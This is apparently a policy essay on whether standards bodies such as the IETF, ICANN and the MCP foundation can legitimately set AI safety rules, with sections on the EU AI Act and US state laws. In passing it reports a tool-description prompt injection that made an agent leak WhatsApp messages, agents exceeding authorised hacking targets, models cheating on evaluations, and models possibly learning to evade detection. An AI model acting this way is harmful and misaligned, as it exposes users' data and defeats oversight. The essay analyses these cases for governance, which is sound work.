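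Those were the best scores under each harness, and they came from different levels of effort. With both at maximum effort, the second score was 98.6 per cent. At low effort the gap was much wider, with scores of 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC Prize says the two harnesses measure different things, and it will publish results from both. A standard that required extra precautions above a score of 80 per cent would have to specify which of the two harnesses to use. That would make different developers' scores comparable, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a better harness than the specified one.

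### What MCP leaves to others

A clause in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification shows the limits of testing. It says users must consent to and understand what happens to their data, but "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives the word its formal meaning only in capitals. The specification also states that MCP "itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

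Capital letters would make little difference because the new rule on conformance tests covers only what another program can observe, such as the messages it receives. A requirement about what an application shows its user needs only a note explaining why there is no test.

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) reports that some products have no way to build in user approval. In products that do, a tool the user has already approved can often gain new abilities without another request for approval.

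The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious tool. The malicious tool had a harmless description when the user installed it, but switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent followed the new instructions and exposed the user's WhatsApp messages. A check of message formats would probably have found nothing wrong.

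The underlying weakness was in the model, which treated a tool's description as an instruction. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, but note that people's susceptibility to scams changes little, whereas developers update their models frequently. An update could make a model harder to fool or introduce a new weakness, so a test result may soon be out of date.

Protocol designers can still limit the damage an attacker does by fooling a model, though this doesn't make the model harder to fool. An individual's draft posted at the IETF would require tools to treat everything a model sends them as untrusted. Engineers could test much of this by sending a tool dangerous requests and seeing whether it refuses them.

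### Testing the developer instead

A standards body that can't specify a model's behaviour precisely can instead set requirements for the developer and have auditors check compliance, much as ICANN checks how registrars respond to reports of abuse.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, and the case helps in comparing the kinds of rule. An interoperability standard would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because intruders act without permission, though good records might have helped investigators trace the agents.

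A behavioural requirement that agents stay within their authorised targets would have addressed the fault directly. OpenAI has since built a test for this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. But if the 0 per cent result came from 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. A good result also may not carry over to the next version, as OpenAI found when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra.

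A process requirement might have helped most if it had specified how to run a dangerous test, including how to isolate the agents, who must watch them and who can stop them. An auditor could have inspected these arrangements before the test began. A rule that only required developers to test their models for hacking ability would have mandated the activity that went wrong.

Existing standards mostly cover how organisations manage AI risks. By 2024, standards bodies were moving from defining terms to describing good management, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, had published guidance on managing AI risks, and NIST had published a voluntary framework. Standards bodies had published less on how to measure and test models. One of the joint ISO and IEC standards,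 ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and audit itself. Outside auditors can certify that the company has done so, but the standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model.

### Capability thresholds and who checks them

The leading developers' own safety frameworks also set capability thresholds. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as automating AI research, the developer is supposed to take stronger precautions. These thresholds apply without proof that the model will misbehave.

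Anthropic runs tests under such a framework before it releases a model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it reasoned partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall and found no concerning new alignment properties. An auditor could check that Anthropic ran the tests, but would need considerable expertise to judge the comparison.

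The measurement problem also affects thresholds. If a standard had set a threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been above or below it depending on how cheating was treated. The standard could require developers to use the highest plausible figure. That would err on the side of safety, but it would also impose precautions on some models that were merely good at cheating.

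Auditors need independence as well as access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the approval process didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

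METR also explains why auditors need to see more than a finished model. It was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It says that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, and that ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

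A multi-stakeholder body could more easily set rules for reporting tests than for model behaviour itself. It could require a developer to state the model's version, the test harness, the number of trials, how it chose the prompts and how it treated cheating. Anyone could check whether a report contained these details. The rules would make a claim of "0 per cent" much easier to assess, although they wouldn't make a dangerous model safe.

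### Keeping the tests current

Formal standards can be slow to change. ISO and IEC typically revise theirs every five years, although a committee can start sooner. MCP's maintainers published their latest revision eight months after the previous one, and it removed sessions, a basic feature (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). So a standard can keep pace with AI, at least when a small group has the final say.

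A safety body could also keep its rules fixed while it replaced the tests. MCP's maintainers do something similar by rating software libraries against a fixed release of their test suite. This gives programmers a stable target while other people can add tests for the next round.

But MCP's tests are public, and its maintainers want programmers to write software that passes them. If a developer trained a model on the questions in a public safety test, the model might learn to pass without becoming any safer. The testers would have to keep at least some questions secret, as ARC Prize does with the puzzles it used to score Astra. This would be awkward for a body like the IETF, which works on open mailing lists. It could publish the method and let a few trusted testers hold the questions, but everyone else would have to take their word for the results.

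## Whether these bodies may bind people who did not take part

If a multi-stakeholder body wrote a testable safety standard, and a government or a group of cloud providers agreed to enforce it, developers that had no part in writing the standard would have to obey it. The standard would also determine how much danger everyone else faced, most of whom would never have heard of the body that wrote it.

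### Three grounds for accepting a rule

Political theorists call a rule legitimate if people have good reason to obey it even when they would have preferred a different one. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes two possible reasons, using phrases from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Rules have input legitimacy, from government "by the people", when they reflect what those who live under them want. They have output legitimacy, from government "for the people", when they solve problems that people can't solve alone or through the market, and serve the common interest rather than that of officials and their friends.

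Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns how an institution turns people's demands into decisions. The process should be efficient, transparent and open to organised groups, and decision-makers should be accountable. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt calls this indispensable but says it can't replace the other two kinds of legitimacy. For example, a body could publish every email and answer every objection even if all its members were engineers from four companies.

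### Why a binding rule needs a stronger case

Scharpf cites the Roman law maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which means that people who consented to something can't claim it wronged them. Voluntary standards rely heavily on this principle. The banks that objected to TLS 1.3 could keep using the older version inside their own networks, so the IETF didn't need to show that it had a right to overrule them. Scharpf says private associations either depend on voluntary compliance or govern "in the shadow of the state", whose laws they need when their members won't comply.

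Consent means less when it is hard to leave. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that people unhappy with how MCP is run could copy its code and start a successful rival, because MCP is so widely used and many of the companies that could back a rival already support MCP.

People exposed to an unsafe model don't have even that option. Suppose a standard lets a model give usable instructions for a nerve agent once in every 10,000 attempts. A potential victim can't get more protection by switching chatbots, because the attacker chooses which one to use. A binding limit also defines when developers have done enough, so those still at risk could reasonably ask who chose it, even though the danger comes from the model and might be greater with no standard.

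National governments only partly solve this problem. Scharpf argues that legitimacy suffers when the people who choose a government aren't the same as the people its decisions affect. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France. Similarly, Californians elect the legislators who regulate many of the leading AI developers, but Kenyans harmed by those developers' models have no vote there. A body open to everyone could in principle represent them better, if they were able to take part.

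### Who has a say

The IETF is open to anyone, but a fairly small group does much of the writing. Khare and others found, in a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues, that the most influential 10 per cent of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of drafts from 2010 to 2019. A few people do much of the work in most voluntary organisations, so this doesn't prove that anyone was shut out. But writing standards takes a lot of time, and companies can pay their employees to do it.

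In her research on the IETF's culture, Corinne Cath found "confrontational working practices" that exclude input from non-profit organisations. These practices may do little harm when participants are deciding the format of a data packet, but they matter more for a safety standard because non-profits are often the only participants whose job is to represent the public.

ICANN has similar problems, although it spends a lot on including people. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) surveyed 467 of its board members, staff and participants about differences in influence, using a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 3. On average, respondents rated the advantage of people with advanced English at 2.21 and that of people from richer countries at 2.18. The averages for race, age and gender were between 1.13 and 1.36. Several respondents said that people with weaker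 English hesitate to take the microphone, though another said that "anybody can learn English anywhere".

Participants from developing countries considered the geographical imbalance a bigger problem than those from richer countries did, but they had about as much confidence in ICANN. Concern about other kinds of inequality also had no significant association with confidence, even among the people it disadvantaged. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders are unlikely to insist on reform, however much they sympathise with it.

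The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, gives most of its formal power to a few large companies. Its eight platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Gold members, the next tier, share one seat on the board and have none on the committee, while silver and associate members have no seats on either. The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and the same eight have held those places since the foundation began.

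All eight are American, so no company from China or a developing country has a seat of its own. Chinese engineers have long worked on IETF standards, many of them for Huawei, but an engineer's agreement there doesn't bind the Chinese government. A Chinese research academy is also developing its own standards for AI agents, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China would have little reason to see a safety rule from the Agentic AI Foundation as more than the policy of its American competitors.

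Developing countries can also seek a say through their governments. In February 2026, India's AI summit produced a declaration, with 88 signatories, that called for wider access to AI. Charles Mok, who doubts that ICANN can be a template for AI, considers this insufficient because civil society had too small a part in it. A treaty can represent a country whose engineers can't afford to attend technical meetings, but it may do little for citizens who disagree with their government.

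### Whether anyone can remove the leaders

Each year the IETF forms a committee of ten people, drawn at random from volunteers who meet conditions such as having attended three of the last five meetings. This committee fills most of the senior posts, including those on the steering group that approves standards. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition to remove a leader, the IETF forms a second committee in the same way, and that committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

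MCP's arrangements are very different:

| | IETF | MCP and its foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute? | Anyone | Anyone can contribute to MCP, but companies pay for influence in the foundation |
| Who chooses the leaders? | Mostly ten randomly drawn participants | MCP's leaders join by invitation, and platinum members appoint all but one of the foundation's board |
| How long do they serve? | Usually two years | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
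| Can contributors remove them? | Yes, through a recall committee | No |

One clear strength of MCP's decision process is that its maintainers develop it in the open. But the two lead maintainers have the final say, and only they can propose changes to how MCP is governed. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter during its first three years.

A small, stable leadership may help a new protocol develop quickly and coherently. It might also improve security, since leaders can insist on protections that others would rather put off. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this and don't accuse anyone of abusing their power, but they point out that other open-source projects function with more accountable leaders. Contributors to Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers, elect its steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, a toolkit for building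 AI models, also has a lead maintainer with no fixed term, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove him.

A dispute in April 2026 shows why this matters. The security firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software takes a start-up command from a settings file and passes it to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the file can therefore run any program on the user's computer. One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified tools. Anthropic replied that MCP's design assumes the settings are trustworthy, so protecting them is the application developer's job.

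Anthropic had a practical argument against the fix, which would have stopped every existing tool of this type from starting until its author did extra work. But the decision was also about who should bear a risk. It affects application developers and their users, who cannot replace the people who made it.

### The .africa dispute

ICANN's decisions are easier to challenge. A person or company harmed by a board decision can ask an independent panel to rule on whether the board broke ICANN's own rules. One of the best-known cases began in 2012, when ICANN invited applications for new top-level domains. DotConnectAfrica, led by Sophia Bekele, and a South African registry supported by the African Union both applied to run .africa.

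ICANN's committee of governments advised the board to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, and the board accepted this advice in 2013. Two years later, the panel found that the board had acted inconsistently with ICANN's articles and bylaws, partly because it hadn't properly examined how the governments reached their advice. The panel recommended that ICANN let the application continue, but did not decide who should run .africa.

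ICANN resumed its evaluation and then rejected DotConnectAfrica again. Its rules required an applicant for a continent's name to have support from at least 60 per cent of the governments there, and ICANN concluded that DotConnectAfrica hadn't shown that it did. It gave the domain to the other applicant.

In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (2026), Bekele alleges misconduct by ICANN's staff and says her evidence never reached a trial. A court blocked her lawsuit because her lawyers had told the panel that she had no other forum, and the law can prevent a party from reversing its position like this. She also argues that winning a review often achieves nothing. By her account, another company won its case and ICANN had to pay it $235,000, but it still didn't get the domains it wanted.

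Bekele was a party to the dispute and lost a valuable domain, so readers should treat her account with some caution. ICANN can fairly say that proving a procedural error doesn't necessarily entitle an applicant to the domain. It also isn't obvious who spoke for Africa. Bekele complains that ICANN turned an African institution against an African applicant, but that institution represented the continent's governments.

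Still, the case shows that an outsider can get a ruling against ICANN's board, whereas MCP's rules don't allow one against its lead maintainers. ICANN has since strengthened the process, and its 2016 bylaws made the panels' decisions binding. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Bekele says a case takes millions of dollars in legal fees, which a company might pay for the chance to run a lucrative domain. A charity that considered an AI safety standard too weak probably couldn't afford to challenge it.

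### How far people trust ICANN

For Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, researchers interviewed people inside and outside ICANN in 2018 and 2019. They asked how much confidence each person had in it, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high):

| Group | People interviewed | Response rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board members | 30 | 100% | 3.00 |
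| Staff | 132 | 72.5% | 3.11 |
| Community participants | 305 | 41.2% | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 34.4% | 2.18 |

The outsiders were people who work on internet governance but don't take part in ICANN. Confidence in ICANN was lower among people further from its centre, but even they rated it slightly above "moderate".

A separate survey covered 860 political and social leaders, mostly from six countries. Those with an opinion rated ICANN an average of 1.70 on a scale of 0 to 3, about the same as the World Bank, but almost half gave no opinion. The researchers didn't survey the general public, because so few people know that ICANN exists.

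The results for developing countries depend on whom the researchers asked. Among ICANN's own participants, those from sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 out of 4 and Europeans 2.42. Among the political and social leaders, South Africans gave ICANN only 1.29 out of 3 and Filipinos 1.27, compared with 1.93 for Americans. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN may have won over participants from poorer regions by helping them to take part. It is also possible that people who dislike ICANN stop attending, or never start. (Neither survey gives a separate figure for China.)

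ICANN participants also trusted the IETF much more than they trusted their own governments on internet policy (3.14 versus 1.96 out of 4). This preference is some comfort to supporters of private governance, but it isn't surprising among people who had chosen to work in a private body.

These surveys measure whether people accept ICANN's authority, not whether they should. People's trust in an institution may not match how well it treats them. The figures are also weak evidence of how the public would react to an AI safety standard. Most internet users can ignore ICANN because the address system works. They might pay much more attention to a private body that had approved a model shortly before it helped someone carry out an attack.

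### Whether expertise can justify authority

Supporters of private governance can reply that government rulemaking can also be unrepresentative. Mueller and Yoo make this point about lobbying, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times more informal contact with the US Environmental Protection Agency than public interest groups did. Voters also have little direct influence over the technical rules that such agencies write.

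A private body might also earn its authority through results. Hardly anyone voted for the people who designed the internet's protocols, but billions of people benefit from their work. According to Schmidt, scholars often defend the European Central Bank in a similar way, by pointing to the effects of its policies.

This is a good defence of interoperability standards, because almost everyone wants computers to connect and can tell when they don't. It is weaker for safety standards, because when no disaster happens, people can't tell whether the standard prevented one or the models were never that dangerous. A disaster would be evidence that the body was doing its job badly, but that evidence would come too late for the victims.

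Experts can estimate a risk without knowing how much of it other people should accept. For example, the number of clean trials a regulator needs depends on how much worse she considers an unsafe release than an unnecessary delay. A statistician can't tell her whether to treat an unsafe release as 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse. A patient waiting for a drug the model might help discover could reasonably choose a lower figure than someone who lives near a likely target of an attack.

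Rough consensus is poorly suited to choices like this. It lets five people prevail over a hundred on technical merit, which makes sense when the hundred have overlooked a bug. If the hundred instead want a stricter limit on a danger they will have to live with, the five can point out the limit's drawbacks, but they can't show that it is technically mistaken.

Mueller and Yoo want civil society groups to help make value judgements, such as how to weigh the public's interest in information about a model against the developer's interest in keeping it secret. They also expect companies to check one another, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. That could stop one company from dominating, but all of them might still prefer a looser safety limit than the public would.

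One solution is to separate the two kinds of decision. Elected governments often set a central bank's goal, such as low inflation, and leave its experts to choose the interest rate. Similarly, legislators could decide how much risk is acceptable, and a multi-stakeholder body could work out how to test whether AI systems stay within that limit. Engineers would then decide the questions they understand best, and voters could remove the legislators who set the limit.

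But the separation would never be complete. Whoever designs a test has to decide what counts as a failure, and that decision can make the same model look safe or dangerous. If the engineers counted only complete instructions for a weapon, a model that gave half of them would pass. Legislators would have to make these choices in advance, which they may not know enough to do, or be able to overrule the engineers afterwards.

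## What happens when law adopts a private standard

A legislature can leave the details of a rule to engineers by attaching legal consequences to a standard that a private body has written. The United States has done this with an IETF standard for phone calls, and the EU does it routinely for products. Both have now tried something similar with AI.

### Signing phone calls

Scammers often make a false number appear on the phone of the person they are calling, such as her bank's. In 2013 the IETF formed a working group called STIR (Secure Telephone Identity Revisited) to deal with this, and it published the main specifications in February 2018. Two industry groups, ATIS and the SIP Forum, worked out how phone companies should apply them and called the result SHAKEN. A call under STIR/SHAKEN goes like this:

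1. The caller's phone company decides how much it can vouch for. It gives the call an A if it knows the customer and knows he may use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it is passing on a call from elsewhere, such as a foreign network.
2. It puts the grade, the two phone numbers and the time into a short message, signs the message with its private key and sends it along with the call.
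3. The company at the other end checks the signature against a certificate, which identifies the signer.
4. That company decides whether to connect the call, label it or block it.

Only approved phone companies can get a certificate. An industry body, the STIR/SHAKEN Governance Authority, sets the conditions.

A phone company that signs its calls under STIR/SHAKEN mostly protects other companies' customers, so it has little more reason to do so than a network has to filter forged packets. In November 2018 Ajit Pai, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), asked the big carriers to have the system running within a year and warned that he would act if they didn't. By the end of 2019 some had deployed it and others had made little progress. Congress then passed the TRACED Act, which required the FCC to make STIR/SHAKEN compulsory and called for its "speedy implementation",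 as Trusty (2026) recalls in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*.

The voluntary phase lasted less than two years, and for more than half of that time the carriers knew that regulation might follow, so it is not a clean test of what they would have done on their own.

The FCC gave large carriers until 30 June 2021 to comply and most small ones a year or two longer. It exempted older parts of the phone network that don't use internet protocols, because the signatures can't travel over them.

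Enforcement relies partly on fines. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a former head of the state's Democratic Party. A company called Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A, and the signatures were valid, but Lingo hadn't checked that the caller had the right to use that number. The FCC fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

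The FCC can also have a phone company disconnected. Each company must describe its precautions against illegal calls in an FCC database, and other phone companies must refuse calls from any company that isn't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database because their filings were deficient. This gets around gatekeepers' reluctance to punish firms they do business with, because a carrier that keeps accepting a removed company's calls breaks the law itself.

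### What the mandate achieved

In August 2026, 47.5 per cent of calls arrived with a signature, up from 42.4 per cent in January. Both totals add the shares for each grade in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026). The August share was the highest TransNexus had seen, but the company considered it far too low to deliver the system's full benefits. Only 33.8 per cent of calls had an A grade.

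TransNexus sells software for signing calls. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) uses data from the hundreds of phone companies that are its customers, so the figures may not represent the whole network. But data from TNS (2026), a competitor, help to explain the low total. In 2025, 85 per cent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. TNS blames the smaller carriers' old equipment, which the FCC also exempted.

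This is still much better than the record of BCP 38, the IETF's advice on forged packets, which no law enforced and which showed no measurable gain in a decade. The mandate probably explains much of the difference, since the carriers' incentives were otherwise similar.

The effect on unwanted calls is much less clear. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion robocalls in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, though some people may have stopped complaining. But robocalls reached a four-year high in 2025, according to ScamVerify (2026), a company blog that relays findings from the consumer group US PIRG.

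A signature shows which company vouched for a call, but not whether the caller is honest. A scammer can rent a real number and get an A, the highest attestation level. TransNexus publishes a monthly ranking of approved companies by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. Standards for identifying AI agents would have the same limitation, even if every website had to use them.

The FCC is now proposing to regulate more of the private system. Its *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), adopted in May, proposes that phone companies be required to take specific steps to vet those that send them calls, and that the Governance Authority oversee phone companies more closely. It would also write the definitions of the A, B and C grades into federal rules. Industry engineers drew up those grades, but if the proposal passes, they will need the FCC's agreement to change a grade's legal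 meaning.

### How a European standard acquires legal force

The EU has a standard procedure for this, and it is using it for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write standards supporting a law. It made its request for the AI Act in May 2023, on ten topics that included risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
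2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the texts. Most of its experts come through national bodies, such as Germany's DIN.
3. The national bodies collect comments from the public and vote on the result.
4. The Commission checks whether the text covers what the law requires. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect.
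5. A company that follows the standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

A company may ignore the standard, but it then has to prove by other means that it complies with the law. National authorities can fine companies that break the law up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For most high-risk uses, however, the company carries out the initial assessment itself and needs no outside approval before selling the system.

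The Commission announced the first citation of an AI Act standard on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. That article requires companies to have written procedures for tasks such as designing and testing their systems, managing data and reporting serious incidents. It is a process requirement, so a company could meet it and still sell recruitment software that treats women unfairly, though the software might then break other parts of the Act.

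### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to finish the standards, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. The standards were so late that companies would have had to comply with the rules before seeing them. The EU therefore postponed the rules through an amendment that took effect in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The amendment's recitals attribute the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

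A private committee's lateness helped postpone a public law's rules for recruitment software by 16 months. Many of the experts on such committees work for companies that would benefit from a delay, which gives them an incentive to work slowly. The subject is also hard, and CEN and CENELEC are usually slow, which can explain the lateness without any stalling. But legislators seem to have noticed the risk. The Commission had proposed starting the rules when standards became available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. The final version makes those dates fixed, so the rules will apply then even if the remaining standards are late again.

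In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform that would cut the average time for a European standard from about six years to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). The reform would also let companies use some unfinished results to show compliance before the full standard is ready. Four years is still a long time in AI. A standard begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not have been ready until November 2026.

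Critics also complain about who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55 per cent of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified came from companies or consultancies. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By comparison, anyone can read an IETF working group's mailing list.

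### Could an IETF text enter by this route?

Under EU law, only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, a similar body for telecommunications, can produce a harmonised standard, so an IETF standard can't become one directly. But any of the three can incorporate an outside text into its own standard, as has already happened with a W3C text.

The W3C's accessibility guidelines tell designers how to make web pages usable by disabled people. The W3C published version 2.1 in June 2018. The European standards bodies incorporated it into their standard EN 301 549, which the European Commission cited that December. Public-sector websites that meet the standard are presumed to conform to EU accessibility law. The guidelines had existed in some form since 1999, so the Europeans were adopting a mature text with years of use behind it, a history that an AI safety standard would lack.

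ISO texts can enter in the same way. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that China's market regulator held a press conference in November 2026 on the EU's adoption of an international standard for AI data quality written under Chinese leadership. But a standard adopted by a European body creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission also cites it.

Prompt Media reports that the October reform would extend the use of outside specifications, under conditions set at European level, and let other standards organisations contribute in urgent or highly specialised fields. Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it. If they do, an IETF standard for identifying AI agents would be a plausible candidate for adoption. ICANN is a much less likely source, because it mostly makes policy for domain names and its bylaws bar it from regulating the services that use them.

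### What judges do with a private standard

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice show how a private standard changes once it has legal effect.

The first case began when James Elliott Construction bought crushed rock to go under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost about €1.5 million. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court about the harmonised standard for the rock. In 2016 the court ruled that such a standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, so EU judges can interpret it.

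If a law adopted an AI standard, the committee that wrote a clause would no longer have the last word on its meaning. Suppose the standard said developers "should" test a model again after a major update. In IETF documents, "should" is formally defined to mean that an engineer may depart from the advice for a good reason. A judge might have to decide whether saving three weeks was a good reason to skip the test.

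The court also held that the presumption of conformity didn't settle whether the rock was good enough under the builder's contract. So a company that follows a harmonised AI standard may satisfy a regulator and still lose a lawsuit.

The second ruling, in 2024, was about public access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. The court ruled that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, and that this need outweighed the copyright objection. It did not decide whether such standards could be copyrighted.

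Many standards bodies get part of their income from selling their documents, so free access threatens their revenue. ISO and the IEC took the Commission to court later in 2024 over its release of European standards that contain their material. They might become less willing to let European standards bodies use their texts, which would slow European standard-setting because it relies on them. The October reform would write the access rules into legislation and create registers of the standards.

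The IETF would not have this difficulty, because it has always published its standards for free. It would probably find the James Elliott ruling harder to adapt to, because it would have to write its standards for judges as well as engineers.

### The code for general-purpose models

Harmonised standards have so far had little to do with the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies fall under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI, and the main guide to that chapter is the code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office drafted it in about ten months. Around a thousand people from developers, universities, civil society and elsewhere took part. The process was multi-stakeholder in many respects, although a public authority convened it and could have rejected the result.

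A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it complies. Signing the code protects a company less than following a harmonised standard would, because only the standard would create a presumption of conformity.

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice applies to models that pose systemic risk, and it consists mostly of process requirements. Under Commitment 8, for example, a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. Even these requirements need explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, and it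 includes a checklist.

Under the code, developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office. The code does not set a maximum failure rate for a model, so no committee has to write a precise behavioural requirement. But the companies make the first decision about how much risk the public should accept.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It's too early to say how strictly the Commission will enforce the rules, but it has legal power that the internet bodies lack.

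### California considers private regulators

California came close to giving private multi-stakeholder bodies a formal role in AI safety. Under the first AI version of the bill SB 813, the state attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met its requirements.

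SB 813 would have rewarded certified developers with protection in lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that certification was originally a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.

The bill would have given developers a strong reason to follow a private standard without requiring them to. It would also have let them choose their certifier, so an organisation that wanted business might have made its standards easy to meet. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies on behalf of injured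 people.

Legislators removed almost all of this. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to draw up criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

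The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one of the auditors, and ignoring a standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place, but that fact doesn't decide the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, accurately calls the framework voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

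The agency can suspend or drop an auditor for a conflict of interest or for misleading reports, so the law disciplines auditors rather than developers. That could still help, because an audit is of little use if the auditor is incompetent or too friendly with the company.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them.

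Illinois's new law requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. It sets separate penalties for first and repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

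The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, which centres on a framework the developer writes itself. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore gives its auditor more to find fault with than one that promises little. The developer also hires the auditor, just as certificate authorities on the web hire their own.

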